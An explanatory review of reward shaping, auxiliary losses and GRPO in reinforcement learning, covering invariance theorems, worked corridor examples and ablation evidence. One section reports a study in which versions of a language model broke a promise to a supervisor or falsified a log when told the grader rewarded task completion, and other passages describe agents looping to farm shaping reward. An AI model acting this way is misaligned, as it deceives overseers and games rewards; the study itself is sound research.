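# Evidence that reinforcement learning agents benefit from shaping rewards and auxiliary signals

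## Shaping rewards, auxiliary losses and what it means to learn from them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent may be a program that plays a video game, the controller of a robot arm, or a language model that solves mathematics problems. In many of these tasks, the reward that defines success comes late or rarely. For example, the agent may get one point for opening the door at the end of a maze, or one point for a correct final answer after a page of working. Designers therefore often add a second signal. They give the agent a small reward for getting nearer the door, entering a new room, or writing a sound intermediate step, or they train its network to make additional predictions. Agents often do better with such additions, but it is much harder to show that they do better because of what they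 learned from the added signal. The signal may simply have risen alongside performance, or it may have helped for a reason unrelated to its content.

### How a reward changes behaviour

At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment (the positions of pieces on a board, the angles of a robot's joints, the text so far), takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The environment then moves to a new state. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which assigns a probability to every available action in every state. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's weights.

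An episode is one attempt at the task, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a point earned on the tenth step adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return, so a short route to the door has a higher return than a long one.

A large family of algorithms, the policy-gradient methods, raises the return as follows. The agent acts for a while under its current policy, and the algorithm records each action and the rewards that came after it. For each action it computes the direction in which to move the weights so that this action becomes more probable in this state. It then multiplies that direction by the advantage, which measures how much better the action did than a baseline such as the average result. The update is proportional to

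Â · ∇θ log πθ(a | s),

where πθ(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s under weights θ, and Â is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the action more probable and a negative one makes it less probable.

The reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier, so it does not identify which actions earned it. If the agent spins in a circle on its way to the door, the spin becomes more probable along with the useful turns. Distinguishing them takes many episodes, including some in which the agent spins and fails. The multiplication also makes rare rewards a problem. An agent that never reaches the door gets the same return in every episode, so every advantage is zero and the policy does not change.

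### What designers add, and how each addition acts

The task reward is the reward that defines what the agent is meant to achieve, and it is the only measure by which to judge whether an addition helped. A shaping reward is an extra reward that designers add to it during training to guide learning, usually with a coefficient λ that sets its weight:

training reward = task reward + λ × shaping reward.

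Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same distinction in the classical definition, where the shaping signal may speed up learning but performance is still judged by the original objective. A shaping reward affects the direction and size of policy updates by changing the advantage. It can also change which policy is best, although one form, the discounted change in a potential function, provably avoids this under certain conditions.

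The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, using an accuracy reward for correct answers and a format reward for placing its reasoning between two markers (*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, 2025). *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of open attempts to reproduce the result, lists several projects that kept the format reward, one that rewarded length instead, and others, such as MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, that rewarded only accuracy. Whether the format reward counts as shaping depends on why the designers used it. It is shaping if they hoped that a separate space for reasoning would produce more correct answers, but part of the task if they wanted tidy output for its own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that real reward functions often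 mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it.

An exploration bonus is a shaping reward for reaching new or surprising situations. It works through the same multiplier, but its main purpose is to change the data the agent learns from. An agent that visits more rooms has more chances to find the door. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) isolates this effect in an experiment with no task reward, where the agent only chooses which images its classifier will train on next, based on an internal estimate of learning progress. Other shaping rewards change the data as a side effect, because any change in the policy changes where the agent goes.

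An auxiliary loss is an extra training objective, such as predicting the next observation. Unlike a shaping reward, it changes the network directly through its own gradient, without first changing the advantage, and it does not mark any action as good or bad. For example, a maze agent that must predict what it will see after turning left has to encode where the walls are. If the policy uses the same internal layers, the agent may then learn the route from fewer successes.

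A shaping reward and an auxiliary loss can carry the same information. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, had language-model agents predict their next observation in a text-based household world and in an online shop. In some runs, a correct prediction earned a shaping reward, which made the responses that contained it more probable. In others, the network trained on the true next observation as an auxiliary loss, regardless of what the agent had predicted. The two methods led to very different outcomes, so a result about "prediction signals" is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

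### The group comparison used for language models

Much of the evidence from language models comes from one policy-gradient method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, and a checker or a scoring model gives each answer a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out the advantage of answer i as

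Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

With an outcome reward, which is given only for the final result, every word fragment of an answer receives that answer's advantage. The advantage depends on the other answers it is compared with. An example with four answers shows how this works and what happens when a shaping reward is added.

| Rewards of the four answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
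|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | no update |
| 1, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.275 | 0.421 | +1.72, −0.42, −0.65, −0.65 |
| 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.025 | 0.0433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

*OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is computed. The table's figures use G as the divisor; software that divides by G − 1 would give +1.5 and −0.5 in the top row.

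A correct answer is reinforced more strongly when it is the only correct one than when there are two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small for questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and so produces large advantages. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that when k of G answers are correct and rewards are 1 or 0, the update for a prompt equals √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the average gradient of the correct answers and that of the wrong ones, so it is zero when the answers are all correct or all wrong.

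Such silent groups are common. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the probability that four answers are all right or all wrong is 0.95⁴ + 0.05⁴, about 81%. For a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of silent groups at 44% with eight answers per prompt. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) adds exploration rewards partly because guidance is scarce on hard problems. The same reasoning applies to a process reward, which is given for intermediate steps.

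The last two rows of the table show the effect of adding a bonus of 0.1 to a wrong answer. When one answer in the group is correct, the bonus raises the wrong answer's advantage from −0.58 to −0.42, still far below the correct answer's. When every answer is wrong, the bonus is the only difference in reward within the group, and dividing by the standard deviation scales it up to the size of a correct answer's advantage. A bonus of 0.01 would give the same advantages in that case. Wang states this cancellation as a general result, which holds as long as the shaping reward accounts for most of the spread within the group. Choosing a small coefficient may therefore not limit a shaping reward's influence on the hardest prompts.

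### Four claims about benefit

Suppose a maze agent receives a small shaping reward for every step towards the door, and by the end of training it opens the door in most episodes. "The agent benefited from the shaping reward" could then mean at least four things.

Saying that an agent learned from a shaping reward could mean only that the shaping reward rose as performance rose. Training logs that record the shaping and task rewards separately are enough to check this, but little else. If the shaping reward is given for steps towards a door, for example, an agent that learns from the task reward alone will also take those steps more often as it improves. A designer who counted the steps without rewarding them would see much the same rising curve.

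Whether a shaping reward improved performance depends on how the agent would have done without it. Designers approximate that comparison with an ablation, in which they train again without the shaping reward, keep the architecture, amount of experience and tuning effort the same, and compare the task reward. One run of each kind is rarely enough, because the seed, the number that fixes a run's randomness, can change the result on its own. A ten-point gap between two runs means little if runs that differ only in their seed also differ by ten points.

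Even a clean ablation doesn't show whether the gain depended on the shaping reward's information about the maze. Removing the reward removes both that information and the extra signal itself, which can matter whatever its content. In GRPO, for example, a group of answers with identical rewards produces no update, but adding any number that differs between the answers produces one. An added signal may also change how much the agent is updated (the training dose), and an auxiliary loss may stabilize the network whatever its target. A placebo reward controls for these effects by replacing the real signal with a random, shuffled or noisy one that has the same form but none of the information. The content effect is the part of the gain that the placebo doesn't reproduce. Studies differ on whether the content helps. In *PAPO* (2026), a mathematics model trained with random scores in place of real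 process scores did worse than one trained on outcome rewards alone. In Wang's experiments on the household tasks, however, meaningless prediction targets worked at least as well as the true ones when used as an auxiliary loss.

The remaining claim is that the final policy serves the task rather than just earning shaping reward. A strong content effect doesn't support this claim, because an agent can learn exactly what a shaping reward contains and do worse at the task as a result. In the maze, approaching a dead end beside the door may earn nearly as much shaping reward as following the true route. The evidence has to come from scoring the policy on the task reward alone. It is most informative where the two rewards favour different actions, since a maze in which every step towards the door is also a step along the correct route cannot separate them. The general form of this problem is the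 mixture of means and ends described by Marklund and colleagues, in which training reinforces a means that has entered the reward whether or not it still leads to the end.

### Learning from a reward and pursuing it

An agent learns from a reward if the reward changes its weights and, through them, its behaviour. Saying that the agent pursues the reward is a further claim about the trained policy, namely that its behaviour aims at getting the reward, so that the agent would give up other things for it. An agent that collects its shaping reward instead of completing the task may therefore have learned from that reward without wanting it.

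Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training an agent with reward does not imply that the agent will seek reward. Turner, an AI alignment researcher, imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is processing trash and bins when the button is pressed, so the updates strengthen that processing. They do not create an interest in the button where none existed. Turner also argues that selecting for agents with high reward does not show that they seek it, because training selects equally for whatever goes along with reward, such as a clean floor. Turner's example is evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness but did not produce creatures whose aim is reproductive fitness. Turner defines a true reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose reward without the completed task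 over the completed task without reward.

Turner later limited the argument to policy-gradient methods of the kind described above, and the essay leaves open what happens when the agent is a language model that has read about rewards before its training begins. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about the essay, records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection applies most naturally to algorithms that plan explicitly for the highest expected reward.

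*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) directly tests reward-seeking in language models. The researchers took intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained some copies of each version on invented documents saying that the automatic grader rewards one behavior and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite, and other copies on documents with the two preferences swapped. The models then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. The gap also widened between early and late versions on a second task, which tempted the models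 to falsify a log.

Beliefs about the grader thus influenced the late model's choices more than the early model's, which is hard to reconcile with the view that reward only shapes habits. One condition resembles the choice in Turner's definition. When the documents said the grader rewarded honesty, the late model rarely broke its promise, although keeping it meant leaving the task undone. This is not enough evidence to call the model a reward optimizer, because the documents may have made honesty more salient in both conditions, and the measure does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that values it as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues also stress that a model loyal to its developers and a model loyal to its grader behave identically wherever the developers and the grader agree. A high task reward in ordinary testing is therefore compatible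 with either loyalty.

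## What theory guarantees about added rewards

A theorem from 1999 identifies a form of shaping reward for which designers can be sure, before any training, that the policy that earns the most with the extra reward is also the best policy for the task. The theorem does not cover whether the extra reward helps the agent learn faster, and theory offers much less guidance on that question.

### The invariance theorem

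The theorem applies to a Markov decision process, the standard model of a reinforcement learning task, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. The potential can be any function of the state, such as the number of subgoals completed or a guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the following shaping reward on top of the task reward:

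F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding this reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The proof adds up the discounted shaping rewards along an arbitrary path s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). The sum collapses like a telescope, and after T steps only its two ends remain:

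γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. The shaping rewards then add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from s₀ shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Shaping also changes Q*(s, a), the best return available after taking action a in state s, to Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action, the best action in each state doesn't change.

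A corridor of five squares, numbered 0 to 4, shows what can go wrong without this form. Reaching square 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, γ is 0.9, and the agent is on square 3. With the task reward alone, leaving is worth 1 and wandering forever is worth 0.

Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for every step to the right. Leaving is now worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. But the agent can also step left for no bonus, step right for 0.5, and repeat. The first bonus comes one step late, so it counts for 0.45, and each later one counts for 0.81 times as much as the one before. The loop is therefore worth 0.45/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.37, and the best policy is never to leave.

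If the designer instead uses the potential Φ(s) = 0.5s, with Φ(exit) = 0, stepping left from square 3 earns 0.9 × 1 − 1.5 = −0.6, and stepping back earns 0.9 × 1.5 − 1 = 0.35. Repeating this loop forever returns (−0.6 + 0.9 × 0.35)/0.19 = −1.5. Leaving returns 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5, which restores the original gap of 1. The step to the right still earns a positive reward in every round. Bahrpeyma warns against the common statement that a loop generates no shaping reward, since the theorem instead establishes that no policy can gain by looping.

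The potential at the exit must be zero. Otherwise, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the return when the episode ends, and it can depend on where and when the agent finished. Marek Grześ showed in 2017 that a nonzero potential in a terminal state can change the solution the agent converges to. In the corridor, subtracting 4 from every potential, including the exit's, makes the loop the best choice again.

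| Added reward | Value of looping | Value of leaving | Advantage of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 for each step right | 2.37 | 1.5 | −0.87 |
| Φ(s) = 0.5s, Φ(exit) = 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Φ(s) = 0.5s − 4, Φ(exit) = 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Φ(s) = 0.5s − 4, Φ(exit) = −2 | 2.5 | 1.7 | −0.8 |

The potential must also be zero when a time limit cuts an episode short, because no later step will subtract it. A neural network that learns the potential during training won't necessarily output zero in terminal states, so the designer has to set the potential to zero there.

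### In what sense the potential form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward that lacks the potential form may make a suboptimal policy optimal, unless it only multiplies all rewards by a positive constant. The potential form is necessary for a guarantee that covers every environment, but a designer who knows the environment may have other safe options.

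In the corridor, a bonus of 0.2 for each step right makes the loop worth about 0.95 and leaving worth 1.2, so moving right is still the best action on every square. This bonus is not a potential difference, which would add the same amount to every endless path from a given square. It makes endless looping worth more than walking to the left end and staying there. The bonus is safe only because of the details of this corridor. At γ = 0.9, the loop becomes the better choice once the bonus exceeds about 0.27. At γ = 0.99, where later rounds are discounted much less, the limit is about 0.02. A designer who relies on a small coefficient needs to know these limits, which are unknown in large environments.

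Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that every non-trivial environment has some shaping rewards that preserve the optimal policies but that earlier potential-based constructions cannot express. A reward that is not a potential difference may therefore still be safe, but its safety needs a separate argument.

### Shaping as a set of initial guesses

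The theorem describes the destination of learning. For one simple kind of agent, a later result describes the route as well. Q-learning is an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards a new target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward and the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. In the simplest version, a table holds one estimate for every pair of state and action.

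In 2003 Eric Wiewiora compared two table-based learners. One receives potential-based shaping rewards and starts with every entry at zero. The other receives only the task reward and starts with every entry at Φ(s). Suppose that both go through the same experience and that, at some point, each entry of the unshaped learner is higher than the shaped learner's by exactly Φ(s). The bracket in the unshaped learner's update is then

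r + γ[max Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)],

where Q stands for the shaped learner's entries. Rearranged, this is r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a), which is the shaped learner's own bracket. Both entries move by the same amount, so the difference remains Φ(s) after every update. Adding the same number to all the actions in a state does not change which one looks best. The two agents therefore behave identically if they always choose the best-looking action, or do so except for a fixed share of random moves.

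Such an agent could have gained the same benefit from a set of initial guesses, which experience gradually overwrites. The shaping reward can therefore help only by making the agent learn faster. Once agents trained with and without shaping have both converged, a comparison would find no difference between them, however informative the potential was.

Bahrpeyma notes that the equivalence extends to related table-based methods but not automatically to neural networks, where changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. The equivalence fails for potentials that change during training, even when the optimal policies stay the same.

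### Why adding a constant to the potential matters

Adding the same constant to the potential of every non-terminal state does not change their ranking by potential or which policies are optimal. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) showed that the constant can still determine whether shaping works, because it affects the first few updates. Every entry in the table starts at the same value, Q₀. The first time the agent tries an action, its entry rises above those of the untried actions only if the total reward for the step is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. Shaping therefore steers the agent from the start only if the total reward is above this threshold for good steps and below it for bad ones.

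In the corridor with Q₀ = 0, the threshold is zero. The potential Φ(s) = 0.5s gives a reward of 0.35 for the step from square 2 to square 3 and −0.6 for the step back, so the agent quickly learns to prefer the correct direction. If the task also subtracts 1 for each step, a common way to encourage speed, these rewards become −0.65 and −1.6. Both are below the threshold, so an agent that has just made the correct move will prefer any action it hasn't tried yet.

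The remedy is to add b/(γ − 1) to every non-terminal potential, which adds b to the reward for each ordinary step. Here, b = 1 cancels the step cost and restores the rewards of 0.35 and −0.6. In general, Müller and Kudenko set b to (1 − γ)Q₀ minus the task reward for an ordinary step.

The shift has a drawback, because terminal states must keep a potential of zero. With b = 1, the potential of square 3 falls from 1.5 to −8.5, so an agent that ends an episode with a move from that square receives a shaping reward of 8.5, whether it reached the exit or ran out of time.

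Müller and Kudenko observed both effects in a grid world whose potential was based on the distance to the goal, which made it a perfect guide. When the agent received a reward only at the goal, it learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched the initial values. When every step gave a reward of -1, runs with the matching shift either succeeded very quickly or failed altogether. In the failed runs, the agent kept returning to squares where the time limit had once ended an episode.

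The constant b also mattered for agents with neural networks. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill, and the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step. Of the values tested, agents solved the task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1. The best policies came from b = 1, as the formula predicts if the network's initial estimates are close to zero. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced, agents learned faster than without shaping when b was zero or negative, but positive values left performance close to zero. Each setting had ten training runs. A potential that seems useless in an experiment may therefore only have the wrong constant.

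Discounting causes a similar problem when progress comes in small steps. If the corridor were longer, the added reward for a step right from square s would be 0.9 × 0.5(s + 1) − 0.5s = 0.45 − 0.05s, which is negative from square 10 onwards. It would still be higher than the added reward for a step left, but a new agent would at first experience both as losses. Müller and Kudenko show that the added reward for progress is negative whenever the improvement in a positive potential is smaller than (1 − γ)/γ times the current potential. They used potentials that grow exponentially, so that equal amounts of progress produce increasingly large differences.

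### When prior knowledge provably saves experience

None of these results proves that shaping reduces the amount of experience an agent needs, and Bahrpeyma lists only a few that do. In 2003 Laud and DeJong analysed shaping in terms of the reward horizon, the number of choices an agent makes before it gets useful feedback on an earlier one. They showed that when the horizon is short, learning time grows with the size of a critical region rather than the whole environment.

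*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how much searching an agent can avoid if it has a rough estimate Ṽ(s) of the best return available from each state. An agent without prior knowledge may have to visit every state, because the reward could be anywhere. Gupta and colleagues measured learning by regret, the total return an agent loses over T episodes compared with an agent that acts optimally from the start.

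Their proof relies on several assumptions:

- The true optimal value is never more than β times the estimate, for some known factor β of at least 1.
- The environment has a finite number of states, and each reward is between 0 and 1.
- An episode lasts H steps, and the agent can reach any given state at only one point in the episode.
- The algorithm knows the task's reward function and only has to learn how actions change the state.

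The algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, modifies an existing method that gives an exploration bonus to rarely tried actions. It uses the estimate Ṽ in two ways. First, it scales the bonuses to Ṽ, so the agent spends less effort on states that cannot be worth much. Second, it caps the estimated value of each state at βṼ(s). If an action's value under this generous cap is still below what the best action in the same state would earn, the agent drops the action after a limited number of tries. It also stops visiting states it could reach only through dropped actions.

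Apart from logarithmic factors, the main term in the upper bound on regret is

H × βṼ_max × √(remaining states × actions × T),

where Ṽ_max is the largest value of the estimate. The corresponding bound without prior knowledge contains H² in place of H × βṼ_max, and all the states in place of the remaining ones. Consider a task of 100 steps that pays a single point, with an estimate that never exceeds the true value and β = 1.5. The first factor falls from 10,000 to at most 150. Ruling out half the states lowers the main term by a further 29%, since the number of states is under a square root. These figures describe guaranteed upper limits, and actual savings may be quite different.

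Simulations in three small mazes agreed with the analysis. Gupta and colleagues made imperfect estimates by multiplying the true values by random factors. The full algorithm had the lowest regret, usually followed by the version with only the ceiling on values. The advantage was large when the agent started in the middle of a double corridor and could use the estimate to rule out one side. It was much smaller in a single corridor, where all exploration leads in the same direction. Very inaccurate estimates slowed learning in mazes with few routes to the goal.

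This is good evidence that the content of a shaping signal can help, because the savings depend on how accurate the estimate is. However, UCBVI-Shaped uses the estimate in its exploration bonuses and its upper limit on values, and never adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. The theorem therefore does not show that adding a potential difference would reduce the experience an ordinary agent needs by the same amount. Gupta and colleagues also note that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and mostly rely on hand-designed rewards that may be biased. The rewards in common use therefore tend to lack both the invariance guarantee and this proof of efficiency.

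### Changing potentials and bonuses that depend on history

The theorem of 1999 assumes that the potential stays fixed throughout training. Many modern methods break this assumption, for example by using the agent's own improving value estimates as the potential. In 2012 Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the result to potentials that change over time. The shaping reward becomes

γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s),

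where Φₖ is the potential in force when the agent leaves s, and Φₖ₊₁ the one in force when it arrives at s′. The sum still telescopes, because each state's potential enters with the same value on arrival and on departure.

Software can easily break this pairing. Many agents store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them again later. If the program updates the potential of the arrival state but keeps the old potential for the departure state, the terms no longer cancel. Updating both restores a valid shaping reward for the current potential. But the agent then has to solve a series of different learning problems, and Bahrpeyma points out that the theory does not describe how well it learns under those conditions.

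A more basic limit applies when the potential Φ depends on the agent's current policy, value estimates or replay buffer contents as well as on the state. According to Bahrpeyma, any guarantee then holds only for an enlarged problem whose states include those quantities, and this does not imply that the original task keeps its optimal policies.

Exploration bonuses have the same difficulty. A bonus for novelty shrinks each time the agent returns to a place, so the same step earns different amounts depending on the agent's history. Such bonuses are not naturally potential differences, and they can change which policy is best. Forbes and colleagues compared three earlier ways of correcting them:

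- Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) pays the bonuses as usual and takes all of them back on the last step of the episode.
- Generalized reward matching (GRM) takes back each bonus in full at some later point in the episode, for example after a fixed delay.
- Policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES) gradually reduces the weight of the bonuses to zero before training ends.

The proofs for PBIM and GRM assume that episodes end and that bonuses do not depend on later actions. PIES needs enough training after the bonuses end for the agent to unlearn any bad behavior they caused.

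The corrections had worked in simple environments. Forbes and colleagues tested them in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which an agent rarely finds any reward without an incentive to explore. Their exploration bonus was random network distillation, which rewards the agent when one network fails to predict the output of another, fixed network, as tends to happen in unfamiliar places. None of the three corrections did better than the uncorrected bonus, which has no guarantee. One likely reason for PBIM's difficulty is that the penalty it uses to cancel earlier bonuses must be large enough to make up for discounting. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps requires a penalty of about 23,000.

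Forbes and colleagues' method, ADOPS, adjusts a bonus only when it would change the ranking of actions. It compares the agent's estimates of future task reward and future bonuses. ADOPS lowers a bonus that would make an inferior action look at least as good as the best one, and raises a bonus that would make one of the best actions look worse than it should. Agents trained with ADOPS did better in Montezuma's Revenge than agents with the uncorrected bonus. The guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory because it assumes that training settles on stable policies, and because the corrections depend on estimates that the agent is still learning.

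Another extension, by Lidayan and colleagues in 2025, defines the potential over the agent's whole history of interaction. Bahrpeyma reports that if such a potential stays bounded and only increases during training, the policy eventually becomes arbitrarily close to optimal. This guarantee applies only after enough training and doesn't limit how much the bonuses can mislead the agent before then.

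### When the optimum is safe but learning suffers

A shaping reward that preserves the optimal policy can still do harm, because an agent with limited training may never reach that policy. Two recent experiments show how much the choice of potential can matter.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) studied agents that must collect rewards while obeying a safety rule. In one grid world, the agent earned task reward by reaching coloured squares and incurred a cost for breaking the rule. A finite automaton, a small diagram of stages, tracked how close the agent was to a violation. The researchers added potential differences to the cost and left the task reward unchanged. They tried an automatically computed potential, which penalised the agent for moving towards a violation, and a cycle-based potential, which penalised it for moving away from the automaton's starting stage.

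Both potentials penalized movement towards danger, but only the cycle-based one led to an optimal result in RECREG, which trains separate policies for the task and for safety. It also made learning steadier, whereas the automatic potential made learning slightly unstable. The difference was greater in a simpler method that combines task reward and safety cost in a single score. There, the cycle-based potential improved both safety and task performance, but the automatic potential caused the policy to collapse into the safest possible behaviour, which earned no task reward.

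These results come from one environment. They do not contradict the theorem, because the experiment does not meet the theorem's assumptions about discounting and bounded potentials. RECREG does not discount costs before a violation, and the cycle-based potential is infinite after one. The results do show that a shaping reward still needs testing even when it has the potential-based form.

The language-model evidence comes from Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*. They first trained four models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to imitate 100,000 example answers. They then derived a reward for every token, or word fragment, from the trained model itself. Under their assumptions, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a token equals

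r + V(next position) − V(current position),

where r is the reward that the example answers imply, and V is an estimate of how much reward is still to come. With γ = 1, the V terms form a potential difference. The log-probability and r therefore have the same optimal policies, and in theory a designer could train on either.

Using the log-probability is simpler because V never has to be calculated. Li and colleagues trained the models further with a reward based on this log-probability, minus the log-probability given by a half-trained version of the same model. For comparison, they also trained versions that kept V as an explicit term in the reward. They then measured each model's win rate, the share of prompts on which GPT-4o judged its answer better than that of the original imitation-trained model.

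Keeping the V term lowered the win rate in every comparison, typically by 2 to 7 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B on the AlpacaEval test, the win rate fell from 60.6% to 58.8%. Mistral-7B had the largest drop, of 7.0 to 8.9 points on three sets of prompts.

In theory, the V term should not change the average update. Like a baseline, it changes the return that follows each token by an amount that depends only on the text so far. When GRPO compares only the totals of whole answers to the same prompt, an exact potential difference cancels out. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to noise in V and to V shifting returns by different amounts at different positions in the answer. They report no repeated runs with different seeds, so the smaller gaps could partly reflect chance. But chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, because the losses occurred in all four models.

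## What correlations between a shaping reward and performance show

Designers can seldom tell from theory whether an added reward will help, so they usually look first at the training log, which plots the shaping reward and the task reward over time. Both rise in a successful run, but one would expect them to rise even if the shaping reward taught the agent nothing.

### Why the two curves rise together

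Shaping reward and performance both rise as an agent becomes more competent. An agent learning a maze, for example, takes more steps towards the door simply because it is improving. Two quantities that rise throughout training correlate strongly even if neither affects the other.

Designers also strengthen the correlation by choosing bonuses for things that skilled players do. Such a bonus would tend to rise with skill even if it were never added to the agent's reward. Selective reporting can strengthen the correlation further. If a team tries ten bonuses and publishes only the run in which the task score improved, its results will show the bonus and the score rising together, whether or not the bonus helped.

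One inexpensive check is to record the bonus in a run that does not pay it. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Run | Bonus at start | Bonus at end | Final task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus recorded but not paid | 2 | 9 | 60 |
| Bonus paid | 2 | 11 | 61 |

Judging by the first run, learning the task accounts for 7 of the 9 points by which the bonus grew in the second run. Without that comparison, the second run would look persuasive, because the bonus grew more than fivefold as the agent mastered the task. When the bonus was paid, it ended 2 points higher and the task score 1 point higher, a difference that a change of seed could easily produce. The second run's curve would have been part of a strong case for the bonus if the unpaid bonus had stayed at 2 and the task score in that run had stopped at 20.

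*Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case. The researchers trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems without rewarding its intermediate steps. During training they tested it on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model reads a worked solution and must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its ProcessBench score rose in parallel with its answer accuracy on all four sets of problems. On two of them, the score climbed sharply within the first 80 training steps, while accuracy improved more gradually. If the researchers had used a process reward, the early rise in the score would have looked like the cause of the slower improvement in accuracy.

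Feng and colleagues also found that models judge solutions better when they can solve the problem themselves. QwQ-32B judged 83% of solutions correctly for problems it had solved, and 72% for problems it had not. They conclude that solving and judging are intrinsically linked, but the difficulty of the problems could explain the gap, since solutions to easy problems are also easier to judge.

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to grade solutions. The model writes its reasoning, labels each step right or wrong, and gives a verdict on the whole solution. The reward depends only on the verdict, not on whether the step labels are correct. The ProcessBench score nevertheless rose from 63.8 to 77.7 for one 4-billion-parameter model and from 60.3 to 85.2 for another. GRPO still trained the step labels, because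 it applies the verdict's advantage to every token.

Their analysis gives a lower bound on how much the model's reasoning must reveal about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ uncertainty about the verdict before reasoning − uncertainty left by wrong verdicts − uncertainty about the verdict once the steps are known.

The last term is small in mathematics, where a solution with sound steps nearly always has the right answer. It is larger for agents that use tools, where a good step may not decide whether the task succeeds. On a benchmark of such agents, the average gain was only 2.5 to 5.4 points across three models, and one model lost 3.2 points on one of the four task sets. Where the steps matter most to the answer, training on the answer alone would also raise the process score, so a rise in that score is least informative about the effect of a process reward.

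### Comparing agents on objectives they were not trained for

*Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020), an early systematic study, used correlation to avoid training a new agent for every candidate objective. The study stored the complete experience of seven agents in each of three Atari games, and of five of those agents in a wood-chopping task in Minecraft. This gave 26 pairings of agent and environment and 2.1 billion time steps. One agent did nothing, one acted at random, and one learned from the task reward. The other four each learned from one of two exploration bonuses, either alone or with the task reward.

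The researchers shrank each screen to 8 × 8 pixels with four shades of grey, so that they could count how often an agent saw each one. From the counts they calculated three objectives that designers often use as exploration bonuses:

- Input entropy is high when an agent sees many different screens and sees them about equally often.
- Information gain measures how much the agent's experience reveals about how the game responds to actions.
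- Empowerment measures how strongly the agent's actions influence what it sees next.

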